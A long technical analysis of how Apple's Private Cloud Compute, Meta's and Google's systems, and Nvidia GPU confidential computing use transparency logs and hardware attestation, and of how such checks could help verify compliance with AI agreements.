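Outsiders read the log mainly through Apple's Virtual Research Environment. Dittmar and colleagues note that ordinary users can also review transparency logs on their own devices, and Apple's guide has an appendix on the data available there. If those records show which measurements a phone accepted, users and researchers could compare them with the public log and perhaps find out afterwards that some users had been shown a false version, known as a split view. Someone would have to organise the comparison, and some of the users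 who saw the false version would have to take part.

When Apple opened the research tools in October 2024, a developer posting as kfreds on the forum Hacker News welcomed them and asked Apple to add witness signatures. The developer works on Sigsum, a transparency log designed to spread trust among several parties. kfreds explained that a device checking a software update needs at least two keys, one to confirm who published the software and one to confirm that it is in the log. Witnesses reduce how much the device has to trust the holder of the log's key. In PCC, Apple is both publisher and log operator, so without witnesses it can vouch for both an image and its presence in the log.

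Apple does not appear to have taken up the suggestion. Its June 2026 post, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, doesn't mention witnesses, and neither do the headings in its July guide. The guide's appendix on how to communicate with the log could cover witnesses without naming them in a heading, but Apple promotes PCC as unusually transparent and would have good reason to advertise witnesses if it used them.

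Even without witnesses, the log offers some protection against Apple itself. kfreds argues that it forces a dishonest operator to lie explicitly, which is a serious business risk. To maintain a split view, Apple would have to sign two contradictory histories and prevent anyone from ever comparing them, because a single saved root could expose the deception. That risk may well deter a public company with a reputation for privacy, but it would be less likely to deter a state that expected to deny everything.

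### The logs at Meta and Google

Meta has another company run its log. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that a user's device compares the server's measurements with a third-party ledger before it connects. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) identifies the third party as Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Meta would therefore need Cloudflare's cooperation, or would have to break into its systems, to show WhatsApp users a false log. Users still depend on a single log operator, which Meta chose.

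The log covers more than server software. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* lists five kinds of entry. Outsiders can audit the binaries, the lists of revoked items and the identities of authorised host machines. The models and the system prompts, Meta's standing instructions to the models, stay private, so the log can show that Meta has changed them but not what it changed. An AI developer could likewise log hashes of its model weights without publishing the weights, though a regulator would then need another way to learn what the hashes stood for.

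Trail of Bits' audit of the system found two problems with how Meta used the log. The more serious, rated high severity, was that nothing enforced the log's namespaces, the labels that show what each entry is for. An attacker could presumably have used an image logged for one purpose in place of one logged for another. The other problem was that entries did not expire. Because releases cannot be deleted from an append-only log, expiry dates or a revocation list are needed to stop devices from accepting a release that turns out to have a security flaw. Both problems were among the 28 findings that Meta addressed before launch.

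Google's arrangement for Private AI Compute looks more like Apple's. Google's technical brief links to instructions for a published ledger, which Google hosts on its own site, and Google appears to run the log itself. NCC Group (2025) examined the log, which it calls T-Log, including the protocol and how binaries are matched to entries. Such a review can find design mistakes, but it does not give the reviewer an ongoing role in checking that everyone sees the same log.

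Another Google system uses a more independent log. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes how the system, which processes data from many users' devices, records its software in Rekor, a log that a non-profit organisation runs. The paper's threat model treats the log's operator as a potential adversary separate from all the others.

An outsider can check a log without reading its contents. Cloudflare, for example, audits WhatsApp's log of users' encryption keys but sees only hashes, not contact details.

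### Regulators or rival states as witnesses

Under an AI agreement, a developer could run the log while several regulators, or states that distrust one another, acted as witnesses. Each witness would need little more than a small computer, a signing key and the last root it had signed. A developer could let a rival state witness its log without showing that state its code. Witnesses would have little work to do, since they would sign when the log changed, not every time someone used the AI system.

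The parties would have to agree on how many signatures to require. Suppose there are *n* witnesses and a root needs *k* signatures. An operator that wants to maintain two versions of the log needs *k* signatures on each, or 2*k* in total. Only *n* witnesses exist, so at least 2*k* − *n* of them must sign both versions, which an honest witness would refuse to do. On the other hand, *n* − *k* + 1 witnesses can stop the log by refusing to sign anything. For five witnesses, the numbers are:

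| Signatures required | Witnesses that must cheat to allow a split view | Witnesses that can block the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A developer in state A might have five witnesses, with one from A, one from its rival B and three from neutral countries. If a root needs only two signatures, the developer can maintain a split view by sending each version to a different pair of witnesses, even if all five are honest. If it needs four, A's witness would need two neutral witnesses to cheat with it. B could not block the log alone, but could with the help of one neutral country. If all five had to sign, B could hold up every release, including an urgent security fix.

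These numbers hold only if the witnesses act independently. Five regulators from close allies might behave more like one witness, so an agreement between rivals should probably include witnesses from both rivals and from countries that depend little on either.

Political refusals would be a risk, but other people could identify them. If B refused to sign, the developer could publish B's last signed root, the new root and the consistency proof between them. Anyone could then check the proof and, if it was valid, see that B had no technical reason to refuse.

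B might also refuse because it objected to a correctly logged release. It would be better to handle such objections separately, because states would otherwise be tempted to use the log check to veto the other side's software. An agreement could require an inspector's signature on each release, with its own rules for disputes, and leave witnesses to confirm only that the log had grown properly.

The main weakness of Apple's arrangement for this purpose is that others must trust the log's operator not to rewrite the record or show different versions of it. Rival witnesses would remove that need, but their signatures protect only those who require them. Apple writes the software that sets an iPhone's requirements, so it could start requiring witnesses' signatures and later stop. Parties to an agreement would want to fix the list of witnesses and the number of signatures in advance, and to run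 checking software that the developer does not control.

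## Making devices refuse software that is not in the log

A log doesn't stop anyone from running unlogged software. Apple could start a server with b204 without logging that software, but the server would have no emails to copy, because phones encrypt their requests only for servers running logged software.

### One request on Apple's own chips

Suppose a user asks her iPhone to summarise an email, and a node running 7c1e does the work. Apple's 2024 announcement and the study by Dittmar and colleagues describe the main steps:

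1. The node starts and measures its software. Apple has signed a list of the code allowed on that particular node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running.
2. The node offers a public key along with its attestation. The Secure Enclave guards the matching private key, which Apple says nobody can copy or extract.
3. The phone asks for nodes. Its message goes through another company's relay, and Apple's load balancer replies with a subset of nodes that are likely to be free.
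4. The phone checks the attestation from each node in the subset. It requires a valid certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware, and a measurement that matches a release in the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request, which consists of the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. It then encrypts the key to that request separately for each node that passed. Engineers call this wrapping the key.
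6. A gateway checks that the phone has sent a valid one-time token and passes the encrypted request on.
7. A node unwraps the request key, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

The attestation has to cover the node's public key as well as its software. Otherwise, according to AI Engineer's write-up, a server could present a reassuring attestation and ask the phone to encrypt to an unrelated key. For example, Apple could run b204 on one machine and have it pass on the attestation of a second machine that runs 7c1e. Because the attestation includes the second machine's key, the phone would encrypt the email to that machine, and b204 could not read it.

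The node uses the same key for more than one request, and *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) classes PCC as a system that refreshes its keys periodically. If an attacker took over a node after it had attested, phones could keep encrypting requests to it until the key changed. The attestation shows the phone what the node loaded, and the node's own defences have to keep other code out after that.

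### When a node fails the check

Apple's load balancer could still send an encrypted email to an unlogged server, but the server could not decrypt it, because the phone had not wrapped the key for that server. Apple's staff could not override this from the data centre, since the phone chooses which servers can decrypt the email before it sends anything.

If one node in the subset fails attestation, the phone can leave it out and wrap the key for the others, so the user would often notice nothing. If they all fail, the phone has nowhere to send the request. Dittmar and colleagues came closest to testing this when they made a Mac send expired tokens. The request failed, and the Mac displayed a message that the service was currently unavailable. The message may be different for a node with the wrong software, because they tested tokens rather than attestation.

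A message like that would protect the email without alerting anyone to a possible compromise, because a user who reads that the service is unavailable will assume an ordinary outage. AI Engineer's write-up treats a mismatch between an attestation and the log as a sign of compromise, possibly a hijacked connection. If a regulator's device made the check, it should keep the rejected attestation, because a genuine signature on a measurement that is not in the log would be strong evidence against the operator.

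### Why an attacker can't choose a victim

Refusal doesn't help if the attacker has a node that passes every check. Apple's threat model includes someone who has physical access to a node and can defeat some of its hardware protections. Such a node might present a valid certificate and the measurement 7c1e while leaking everything it decrypts. Apple tries to prevent the attacker from steering a particular person's requests to that node, and calls this approach *target diffusion*.

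The service must verify that a request comes from an eligible device without identifying the device. It uses *blind signatures*, which let someone sign a token without seeing it. In the simplest version, the signer has a public key (*n*, *e*) and a private exponent *d*. The phone picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends *m·rᵉ* mod *n*, which looks random to the signer. The signer raises this to the power *d* and returns *m^d·r* mod *n*. The phone divides by *r* to get *m^d*, a valid signature on *m*.

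PCC signs tokens in two stages. An identity service first checks that the user and device are eligible and signs a long-lived token. The phone later sends that token through the relay to a separate service, which signs a batch of one-time tokens. AI Engineer's write-up compares the one-time tokens to arcade coins, because a machine can check that a coin is valid but not who bought it.

Dittmar and colleagues moved tokens from one Mac to another, and the service accepted them, even when the researchers swapped only the one-time tokens and left the long-lived one in place. Apple's documentation says that PCC checks that each one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it, so they reported this as a flaw. It weakens Apple's control over abuse more than it weakens anonymity.

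The relay hides the phone's internet address from Apple's servers, which handle the request. The relay's operator, which AI Engineer's write-up names as Cloudflare, can see the address but cannot read the request. An attacker who wanted to steer requests by address would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer. The arrangement also depends on Apple and the relay operator not sharing what they know.

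Finally, the phone wraps the request key for only a subset of nodes. Apple gives no figures in its announcement, so assume that PCC has 10,000 nodes, that an attacker controls one of them, and that each request goes to a random subset of 40. The chance that the attacker's node is in the subset is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. Controlling more nodes helps, but the attacker needs a lot of them:

| Nodes the attacker controls | Chance that at least one is in a given subset |
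|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% |

These figures may overstate the danger, because a node in the subset can decrypt a request only if it receives that request. If the load balancer sends each request to only one of the 40 nodes, one bad node can decrypt only one request in 10,000.

However, the risk grows with each request. A user who makes 500 requests has about an 87% chance of getting the bad node in at least one subset. The content of a request may also identify her, since an email usually contains names. Target diffusion therefore stops an attacker from targeting her, but the attacker could still recognise her if one of her emails reaches the bad node.

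An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could put the bad node in every subset. Apple says the balancer's choices are "statistically auditable", which means someone could collect many subsets and look for nodes that appear too often. In 1,000 subsets, an ordinary node in the example would appear about four times and the attacker's node 1,000 times. An attacker who included the bad node less often would be harder to spot, particularly because the real balancer favours available nodes, so some honest nodes will appear more often than others.

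An auditor who collected subsets by sending real requests would also run into Apple's usage limits. Dittmar and colleagues found that one long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, and that as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day could get it suspended for a month or two. A serious audit would therefore need many devices.

### Cheating widely or not at all

An operator that wants to cheat can't treat inspectors differently from everyone else if it can't tell who is sending a request. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from someone who keeps the evidence and compares it with other people's. An operator that shows a false log to the senders of 100 requests has a 90% chance of avoiding all these checkers. The chance falls to 37% for 1,000 requests and below 1% for 5,000.

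The operator can therefore cheat a few people it hasn't chosen, which is rarely worth much, or cheat many and almost certainly be caught. So a small number of checks can deter widespread cheating on an AI agreement if the checks look exactly like normal use.

It is hard to make checks look like ordinary use. A researcher who downloads the log with Apple's research tools doesn't behave like an iPhone owner, and an inspector who arrives by appointment is also easy to recognize. The argument that checks will expose cheating is also weaker for an AI developer that needs only one forbidden training run, because it doesn't have to cheat widely.

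### Settings that change while a node is running

Apple's security guide shows that the phone's decision involves more than comparing one measurement with one log. ConductAtlas's *Change record* (2026) dates a major revision of the guide's contents page to 7 July 2026 and notes a smaller change on 14 August. Besides the run-time settings an inspector has to consider, ConductAtlas's copy of the July text lists "cloud-distributed assets" that also manage a node's behaviour between restarts.

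Apple's attestation covers all the code on a node but not its settings. Suppose 7c1e had a setting for how much diagnostic information a node sends out. Apple could raise it on a running node without changing the measurement. Husain and Nguyen similarly point out that being able to audit the log does not establish how every configuration, model or other asset affects privacy.

The published code can limit the damage a setting could do by accepting only harmless values, so an inspector would have to examine the worst setting the code allows, not just the one in use. The guide helps by listing the programs that read these settings. For an AI rule, it would be safer to log any setting that could affect compliance and have the node attest to it. For example, if a developer could switch off a model's safety filter with a setting, measuring the filter's code would not show whether the filter was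 on.

### Nodes that check other nodes

The July guide also describes *transitive trust*, in which one node checks the attestations of others on behalf of the user's device. PCC now has an agent that runs on proxy nodes and coordinates tools across several other nodes. The device can't easily check all of those nodes in advance, because it may not know which tools the task will need, so it checks the proxy and relies on it to check the others.

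This is reasonable as long as the proxy applies the same rule as the phone. The proxy's software is in the log, so inspectors can examine how it makes the check. But a mistake in that check could expose every request that passes through the proxy, even if the phone's own checking code is perfect. Unlike the load balancer, the proxy can also read the request. Inspectors should find out how it chooses the next node, because if it could choose based on the request's content, an attacker could use it to target people after all.

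Another new component handles conversations over a persistent connection and keeps limited information between requests. If the whole conversation stays with the same nodes, the 0.4% in the example applies to each conversation instead of each message. An attacker would succeed less often but learn more each time.

### Withdrawing old releases

Because the log is permanent, it still contains releases that turned out to be dangerous. If phones accepted every logged release, an attacker able to start a node with an old one could exploit a flaw that Apple had since fixed, such as the one Drinor found in the node's setup program.

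Apple can prevent this on its own chips because it approves code for each node individually and can stop approving the old release. This should keep out an intruder, but Apple could still approve the old release again, and the phone would find a valid signature and a genuine log entry.

Besides checking expiry dates, a device could require a minimum version to avoid running older, unsafe releases. The July guide has no heading on withdrawing releases, though the section on release transparency may cover it. An agreement on AI should include explicit rules for withdrawal, since a developer could otherwise go back to an approved but unsafe version without technically violating the agreement. The parties would also need to decide who could withdraw a release, because whoever holds that power could use it to shut down a rival's service.

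### The records a user can export

A user can ask her device to record the requests it sends to PCC. Apple's privacy page of September 2026 calls this record the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report. On a Mac, the report can cover the last 15 minutes (the default) or the last seven days, according to Apple's support page. The user exports it as a JSON file, which other programs can read.

Apple warns that the record may omit recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. More importantly, the record covers only seven days, while Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a release. If a phone sends emails to b204 in early March and inspectors discover the copying at the end of May, the user can no longer produce a report for March unless she exported one at the time. Even an exported report would help only if it identified the software that the node was running.

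Longer records would make it easier to find out later who had received a false version of the log. They would also leave a more detailed history of the user's activity on her device, which a privacy service has good reason to avoid. An AI regulator would face less conflict between these aims and could keep every attestation for years.

### The objection that Apple controls both ends

Apple writes the server software, keeps the log, and writes the iPhone software that checks whether the server software is in the log. It could send out an iPhone update that skipped this check, and iPhones would then stop refusing software that is not in the log.

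The usual reply is that outsiders can inspect the phone's software too. Apple has published source code for the program that handles PCC requests and the component that validates attestations. Dittmar and colleagues examined the compiled programs on macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2 and found that the device does validate the node's attestation. An update without the check would also go to a vast number of devices, any of which might belong to a researcher.

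Inspecting the iPhone software helps guard against the risk that Apple might quietly drop the check for everyone, but it has limits. The researchers used a special research iPhone, and their findings apply only to the versions they tested, so someone has to repeat the work after each update. The developer Saagar Jha also pointed out in 2024 that Apple's licence for the source code lasts only 90 days. Inspecting one phone also can't rule out that another phone received a different update.

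In a comment collected on the same blog as Jha's, a developer posting as mike_hearn argued that Apple could certify a key made outside its normal manufacturing process and use it to sign false measurements. Even a perfect checker on the phone would accept them. In ordinary confidential computing, one company makes the chips and holds the signing keys while another runs the service, so neither can easily cheat alone.

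*OpenPcc* (2026), a design for a similar service on commercially available hardware, requires that the party running the service not also vouch for it. PCC on Apple's own chips doesn't meet this requirement. Publishing the phone's code lets outsiders see which evidence the phone accepts, but that evidence still depends on Apple.

### How much protection comes from ordinary hardening

The security engineer Eric Chiang argues that much of PCC's protection comes from ordinary hardening of the software. Apple's description gives this considerable support. The node has no debugging mode. Apple wrote the parts that control and dispatch AI requests in Swift, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Separate processes first read each request, so an attacker who takes over one does not immediately control the rest. The system also regularly replaces the memory areas that hold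 user data, in case any of that data remains.

Apple's hardening would protect users from intruders and careless staff even if phones never checked an attestation. A company that only wants to run a safer AI service might therefore get most of the benefit by copying that hardening, with much less work than building a log and a network of anonymous relays.

Hardening protects much less well against the operator, which can remove it in the next release. Only the phone's check would force the operator to log the weakened version.

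## Producing the same evidence on Nvidia GPUs

Apple's hardware measures all the code on a node and signs the result. A server with Nvidia GPUs has no single component that can do this. The GPU can attest to itself, and the CPU can attest to the operating system and programs, but someone has to link the two reports before they count as evidence about one machine.

### How a GPU attests to itself

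Nvidia introduced confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell, the newer generation that PCC uses. It has published few specifications. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, filled many of the gaps by modifying the open-source part of the H100's driver to record what it did, then comparing the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. Their study and Nvidia's documentation give this sequence:

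1. Nvidia burns a private signing key into each chip during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software, firmware or host system ever gets access to the key.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. It also derives an attestation key, and the fused key signs a certificate for it.
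3. The checker sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains the nonce, details that identify the driver and firmware versions, and 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or its configuration.
5. The checker follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
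6. The checker downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions of the driver and firmware, checks the signature on them and compares them with the report.
7. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and it will accept work.

The nonce stops an operator from reusing an old report. Without it, Google could save a GPU's report in March, load different firmware in April and keep presenting the March report. Trail of Bits found a similar freshness problem in WhatsApp's system. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results of a check, includes a line for whether the nonce matched.

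Firmware that matches Nvidia's reference values isn't necessarily safe. Old firmware with a known flaw still has a genuine signature, and Nvidia may still offer reference values for it. The check's results include the driver and firmware versions, so the relying party can set a minimum version, much as a phone would need to do to refuse an old PCC release.

### Why the GPU needs a protected CPU

The CPU runs the operating system, decrypts the request, loads the model and sends work to the GPU, so an administrator who controlled the CPU could read the user's email before the GPU processed it. Nvidia's system therefore requires a CPU that can isolate an entire virtual machine from the host, meaning the physical machine's own software and its administrators. Intel CPUs do this with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD CPUs do it with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV).

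The connection between the two chips also needs protection, because someone with access to the server could tap it. When the GPU starts, the driver inside the virtual machine establishes a shared secret with a small processor on the GPU. Both sides derive separate keys from that secret for different kinds of traffic. Encrypted data then passes through shared memory. The host can read this memory but can't decrypt the data.

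Inside the GPU, the data sits unencrypted in a protected region that can take up about 90% of the memory. Nvidia relies on a firewall to keep the host out, and its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package. Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading every position in the 16 MB area through which a host normally controls an H100. With protection on, 99.78% of the positions returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not documented these values, and the researchers asked it to explain why the host needs them.

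Suppose an operator runs b204, the image that copies emails, on a server with a genuine H100. The GPU's report would pass every check, because the copying happens on the CPU. The two reports divide the work as follows:

| What the checker wants to know | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU? | GPU report |
| Has Nvidia approved its firmware? | GPU report |
| Are its security settings correct? | GPU report |
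| Which firmware and operating system started the virtual machine? | CPU report |
| Is the Nvidia driver unmodified? | CPU report, if the measurements cover the disk that holds the driver |
| Which program handles the request? | CPU report, on the same condition |
| Which model is loaded? | CPU report, but only if measured software hashes the weights and records the result |
| What does the program do with the data? | Neither report, so people have to inspect the program |

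The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads into it, but not the driver itself, according to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) by the security firm CENSUS, which tested TDX with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud. Nvidia's reference values can be confusing here because some are labelled "driver", and a developer asked on Nvidia's forum what these cover (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). A malicious driver could load genuine firmware and then interfere with the encryption between the CPU and the GPU. The CPU side therefore has to check the driver, for example with a hash that covers the whole system disk.

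A TDX report contains a measurement of Intel's TDX module, another of the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and four registers that software can add measurements to during startup and afterward. To add a measurement *m*, the CPU replaces the register's value *R* with H(*R*, *m*), the hash of the two together. Software can't undo this, so a program that starts late can't erase evidence of what ran before it. The report also has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data, which can be used to link the CPU report to other evidence.

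### Tying the two reports together

If nothing connected the reports, an operator could show a CPU report from one server and a GPU report from another. Intel offered a way to check both at once, but it did not work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its test in April 2025, so the firm connected them by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce to the server.
2. The server creates a new key pair and a certificate for it. It puts the nonce and the certificate's hash in the free 64 bytes of the CPU report.
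3. The client checks the signature on the CPU report, compares the measurements with the values it expects, and confirms that the nonce and certificate match.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection using that certificate, so it knows it is talking to the virtual machine that produced the report.
5. The server confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode, not in development mode and ready for work. It then has the GPU attested and sends the client the signed result.
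6. The client checks the result against its own policy and sends its data over the same connection.

The server, not the client, chose the GPU's nonce in step 5, so the client relied on the server's software to get a report from the GPU that would do the work, rather than pass on one from a better GPU elsewhere. The report also leaves out the GPU's ready state, so the client had to trust the server for that. Trusting the server is reasonable if the CPU measurements cover the software that makes these checks. If they don't, the client learns very little from a valid GPU report about the server it is using.

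In Intel's documentation, Intel verifies the CPU's evidence and Nvidia's remote service independently verifies the GPU's. Using these services saves a client a lot of work, but the client then depends on them as well as on the chips. CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service during the test, apparently unintentional, and advises clients to compare the values the service returns with the original report. A regulator could avoid depending on the services by running the checks itself, since it has access to the certificates and reference values.

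Doing so would still require trusting Intel. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each machine's attestation key. Intel could therefore sign a false report with a certificate chain that still looks correct.

The client in this test, like an iPhone, withheld its data until the checks passed. A relying party could also withhold a key. CENSUS describes one arrangement in which the server's disk is encrypted and an outside service releases the key only after a valid attestation. An AI developer could store its model this way on somebody else's servers. The service could later refuse to release the key again, but a server that already had it might keep running until it restarted.

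### What outsiders can inspect

Both studies ran into closed components. This was the position they found in 2025:

| Component | Maker | What outsiders had |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's kernel module | Nvidia | Source code |
| The CUDA driver, which programs use to send work to the GPU | Nvidia | Binary only |
| GPU firmware | Nvidia | Binaries for some parts, and no public account of how one of the security processors gets its firmware |
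| The program that signs TDX reports | Intel | Source code and a reproducible build |
| The TDX module | Intel | A measurement, but no official way to rebuild the module and reproduce it |
| The virtual machine's startup firmware | Google | A signed binary and a tool for checking its measurement, but no source code |

CENSUS rebuilt Intel's signing program and got exactly the expected measurement. Inspectors of PCC's own software could not get such a match in mid-2026. CENSUS could also predict the exact value of one of the four TDX registers from an operating system image it had built. For the TDX module and Google's firmware, it had to rely on Intel and Google.

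Nvidia's firmware is even harder to examine. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor on the GPU produces the attestation report, because Nvidia's patents indicate one and an Nvidia talk indicates another. They note that this makes no difference to a user, since Nvidia's design treats both as trusted. But an inspector would need to identify the component that signs the report before checking how it does so.

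Apple published readable startup firmware for its own chips, but the standard Nvidia system has no equivalent. A successful check shows that the GPU is running firmware that Nvidia released, and the relying party has to trust Nvidia about what that firmware does.

### Nvidia's reference values are public but not in a log

Nvidia distributes its reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service that provides them describes it as a central repository maintained by the company. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows how to list and download the available manifests, which cover network cards and switches as well as GPUs.

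This makes the values public, but Nvidia doesn't appear to record them in an append-only log. Someone with access to Nvidia's signing keys could create firmware with a backdoor, sign a manifest for it and give that manifest to only one customer. The customer's check would succeed. Nvidia could then delete the manifest, and nobody else would have any reason to know it had existed.

The download process could make this easier. The example in Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* includes a key from the user's developer account, which would identify the requester to the server. Apple worked hard to keep its own servers from identifying PCC users.

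Nvidia could fix the problem without revealing anything new, because the manifests are already public. Nvidia already records signatures for some of its cluster software in Rekor, the public log that Google also uses. Outsiders could fix part of the problem by downloading the full list of manifests every day and recording each manifest's hash in their own log. A client could then refuse any manifest that wasn't in that log. Apple could also log the GPU measurements that it accepts in PCC, but it has not said whether it does.

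### What Apple added on Google Cloud

The version of PCC that Apple announced in June 2026 uses Nvidia's confidential computing, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the GPUs are Blackwells. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes Titan as a low-power microcontroller that Google installs in its servers and network equipment to identify and measure them. Titan sits in front of the memory that holds a machine's startup software, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*.

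Apple's setup differs from an ordinary rented confidential virtual machine mainly in the host, the keys, the hardware and the number of companies that a user has to trust.

Ordinary confidential computing is designed to protect a virtual machine even if its host is malicious. Apple instead counts the host's firmware and operating system among the components that users depend on, and says its transparency rules apply to them, which is why the open-source host stack it built with Google matters. Apple says it includes the host because it does not want to rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

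Gu and colleagues found clues of this sort on the H100. The driver encrypted the commands it sent to the GPU but not their headers, which could sometimes reveal the type of command. They also timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that the largest took noticeably longer. Neither leak exposed a user's data, and the researchers suggested fixes for both. But a malicious host is ideally placed to collect such clues. Running published software would leave the host with no program for collecting them, unless someone tampered with the machine.

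Google's servers have no Secure Enclave, so Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input. An attacker who took over the program that reads incoming requests would still be outside that virtual machine. Apple also runs the request-reading program in its own isolated process and frequently restarts the shared software that runs the models.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. It presents this as a defence against supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with equipment before or during delivery. Checking GPUs against the ledger could also help against an attacker who bought an identical GPU and extracted its key. The certificate check would still succeed, because Nvidia made that GPU, but the ledger check would reject it because it did not belong to PCC. Apple calls the ledger "cryptographically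 verifiable", but does not explain in its announcement who can read it or whether phones consult it.

Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. If an attacker persuaded an engineer at one vendor to sign a false measurement of the host's firmware, the other vendor's hardware would still sign the true measurement, and the two would not match.

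InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not break the system. How far that holds depends on the components and the pairs of vendors, which Apple has not named. Google makes Titan and also runs the data centre, so if the two roots of trust for some component were Titan and Intel, a user worried about Google would be depending on Intel alone. It is also unclear whether the conclusion holds for the GPU's firmware, because the standard GPU report depends on Nvidia's root of trust alone. Some H100 boards have a separate chip from Microchip that also checks the GPU's firmware, but Apple has not said whether it uses something similar.

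Even so, this arrangement partly answers the objection that Apple vouches for its own servers. *OpenPcc* also objected that others couldn't adopt Apple's design because it relied on proprietary hardware and a closed ecosystem. Other companies can buy or rent Blackwell GPUs and Intel CPUs with TDX, but Titan is Google's own chip, and Apple still approves the software and controls the log.

Moving to another company's data centre also raises a new legal question. InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. If the protections work, Google would have only encrypted requests to hand over, and without Apple's approval it could not add a program to copy their contents. But Google would still have the machines, and a government could try to make it tamper with them.

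Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, placed these measures in a wider scheme at the Confidential Computing Summit in June. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports his four levels of security for cloud AI:

- Level 0 relies mostly on the provider's policies.
- Level 1 adds a sealed environment that outsiders can audit, with measured startup and logs that resist tampering.
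- Level 2 adds verifiable transparency, anonymous access and protection against targeting particular users.
- Level 3 adds defences against advanced side-channel attacks and compromised hardware supplies, and reduces trust in the cloud provider.

Apple wrote the scale and its own system fits the top level, so the ranking is not neutral. It is still useful because it distinguishes buying confidential computing from doing what PCC does. A company that rents a confidential GPU and publishes nothing could meet much of level 1 but would not reach level 2.

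### What Apple had delivered by December 2026

Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. It promised the updated security guide and details of the research programme for later in the year. The last column of this table relies on public announcements, so Apple may have done more than the column shows.

| Part of the system | What the companies said in June 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
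|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs answering PCC requests | Nvidia said PCC was already using them | InfoQ still described a preview in July, with locations and capacity undisclosed |
| The full set of protections | Due in stages over the summer | Apple does not appear to have announced that it finished |
| Hardware ledger and two roots of trust | Apple described both as existing features | No public explanation of how outsiders can check them |
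| Open-source host stack | Google said it had built this with Apple | No published outside review that compares the code with live servers |
| All binaries | Apple promised to publish them | No apparent announcement of a complete set |
| Research tools and access to live nodes | Apple promised both | No apparent announcement of a launch |
| Updated security guide | Due later in 2026 | A July revision, but without a heading on Google Cloud or Nvidia |

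ConductAtlas lists dozens of topics in the July revision, including new ones on video analysis and speech. The hardware section still describes custom-built servers, and none of the headings mentions Intel, Google or Nvidia. The update Apple promised in June may therefore be a later revision.

The delay matters because the system was handling requests before outsiders had the promised means to inspect it. If Apple's 90-day deadline also applies to Google Cloud, Apple should have published any image logged in June by the end of September. PCC on Google Cloud is good evidence that a large company considers the design practical on Nvidia hardware, but much weaker evidence that outsiders can verify it there, because they still rely mostly on Apple's description.

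### The cost in speed, and how many GPUs it covers

Encryption slows data transfer between the CPU and GPU. It also makes each piece of work on the GPU take slightly longer to start, which matters most when the pieces are small. Checking the attestation adds little delay because it usually happens once, when the server starts.

Nvidia measured the loss on its HGX B300, a Blackwell server with Intel TDX, using a large open-weight model from the Qwen family. It compared the number of tokens (pieces of text) each GPU produced per second with confidential computing on and off. Every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

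| Simultaneous requests | Loss with prompts of 1,024 tokens | Loss with prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss across the 14 tests is about 3.9%, so Nvidia's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is somewhat high. At the worst loss measured, a service that needed 1,000 GPUs would need about 81 more to do the same work. That is a real expense, but probably not enough for a regulator to drop the idea.

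These are Nvidia's own figures, for one model on one type of server. Nvidia says it also recorded the delay before the first token, which users notice most, but its table does not include it. The tests also left out Apple's additions, such as the separate virtual machine for keys and the frequent restarts. Apple's announcement gives no performance figures.

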